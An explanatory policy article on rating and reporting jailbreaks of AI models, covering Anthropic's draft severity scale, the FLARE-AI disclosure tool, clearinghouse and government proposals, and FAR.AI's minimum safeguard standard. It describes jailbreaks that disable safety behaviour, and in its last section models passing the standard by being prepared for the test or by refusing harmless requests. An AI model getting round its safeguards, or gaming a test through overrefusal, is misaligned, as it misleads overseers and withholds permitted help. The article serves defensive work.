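Companies can't fix every jailbreak at once, so they need a way to decide which are urgent. In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partners in Project Glasswing. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

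The rating combines scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

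Adding the scores gives a provisional level, but if capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria. Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because a jailbreak exploits something fundamental in the model that would take a long time to patch. A weakness in the weights could therefore be rated higher than one that a new filter would fix, even if both currently give an attacker the same help.

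Two of Anthropic's examples mark the ends of the scale, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4, and a database attack that anyone could copy from common tutorials would be CJS-0.

A third example shows how a jailbreak's rating can change over time even when the model does the same thing. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding the flaw that month, and assumes that no other tool could find it. The capability gain would be large. The same jailbreak today would provide no gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell, and its rating would drop to CJS-0.

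Measuring the gain this way makes sense for a single output, since a company shouldn't treat the rediscovery of a famous flaw as an emergency, but it is less suitable for judging a technique. A new jailbreak that researchers used only to find Log4Shell would score zero, even if it could also uncover unknown flaws. Amazon's report on Fable 5 had left the same uncertainty.

Companies may also underrate a jailbreak that affects several of them. Suppose one technique gets the same dangerous help from eight companies' chatbots. If each company counts the other seven chatbots as tools the attacker already has, all eight can report no capability gain, and none has an urgent reason to fix it. Anthropic's draft doesn't clearly rule this out, because its baseline includes publicly deployed resources. The companies could avoid the problem by rating the technique once for all affected systems and comparing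 it with what an attacker could do without any jailbreak.

On the discoverability axis, a technique gets the full score if it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a jailbreak posted on social media would be rated as more serious than the same jailbreak reported privately to the company. If companies tied rewards or deadlines to the rating, they would penalise researchers who report privately.

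CNAS had proposed its own four axes on June 26, shortly before Anthropic published its draft. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how widely people can obtain it. The fourth, depth, measures whether the technique works for one reply, a whole conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. Anthropic's scale doesn't score depth separately, but it seems worth recording because the same model can behave quite differently as a chatbot and as an agent.

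### One report to every company

A severity rating is useful only if the affected companies hear about the jailbreak. In March 2025 more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, they wanted AI companies to give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly. Outsiders need permission because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the provider's terms of use.

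Longpre and others have since built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, which they describe in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). It turns one report into a standard file and selects the developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it. They estimate that filing the same report separately with a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The form has up to 30 questions, six of them required. When they released the tool in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

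FLARE-AI would have spared Barton-Cooper much of his search for contact addresses, but it can't make a company act on a report. For example, CERT/CC reached seven companies, and its notice includes only one reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected companies and governments at the same time, and keep the details secret for a limited period while the companies made repairs. Afterwards the finder could publish and receive a bounty, and the clearinghouse would report how long each company had taken. Publishing repair times is the most promising part of the plan, since it would show whether a company fixed a shared jailbreak in a week or released two more models with it. In the meantime, they ask companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements so that researchers can warn other developers.

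Their approach is based on how software companies handle vulnerabilities, but the comparison has limits. When several products contain the same faulty software, its maintainer can often write one fix for all of them. A jailbreak shared by eight chatbots may need eight repairs, because the models were trained differently, although companies could exchange examples for training their classifiers. For open-weight models, the secrecy period has no clear end, because some people will keep running the vulnerable version indefinitely. A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for the world's most capable systems, making it an attractive target for thieves.

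CNAS would give the central role to the US government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test variants on models across the industry and decide when to allow publication. Their tests would show how broadly Amazon's technique worked, which Anthropic and the White House could not settle in June. The agencies could also examine classified risks that a private body couldn't. But researchers and companies may hesitate to report a jailbreak to a government that has just taken a product offline because of one, and Chinese developers have even less reason to cooperate.

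A modest version of such sharing already exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to exchange this kind of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Anthropic also opened a channel only for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers who use it are not paid, but they don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and are explicitly allowed to inform other companies.

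### A floor for every developer

Reporting helps with jailbreaks one at a time. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards would instead set out which attacks every leading model should withstand. Version 1.0 contains a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and methods for combining them. FAR.AI limited the requirements to attacks that some developers already defend against in their commercial products, so a company that falls short can't claim that the technology doesn't exist. Governments could require AI systems they buy to meet the standard, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

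A minimum standard directly answers the weakest-system argument because it makes the weakest systems harder to jailbreak, whereas a prize for the best safeguards would mostly improve the strongest ones. FAR.AI also acknowledges that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure.

The main risk is that developers will prepare for the test. Grok 4.5, for instance, almost completely resisted Barton-Cooper's template but was jailbroken by hundreds of FAR.AI's combinations. FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks private, which makes preparing harder. A developer could also pass by having its filters block far more harmless requests, unless the test counts those refusals too. FAR.AI also has an interest in the outcome, since it tests models for developers and governments and a widely adopted standard would probably bring it more of that work.

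A fixed floor also treats all leading models alike, although jailbreaking a more capable one lets an attacker do more. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreement on how safeguards should strengthen as models become more capable. One could set a floor for all models and raise it for those that can do what no openly available model can. Developers of open-weight models would find even the basic floor hard to meet, because users can run the models without filters.
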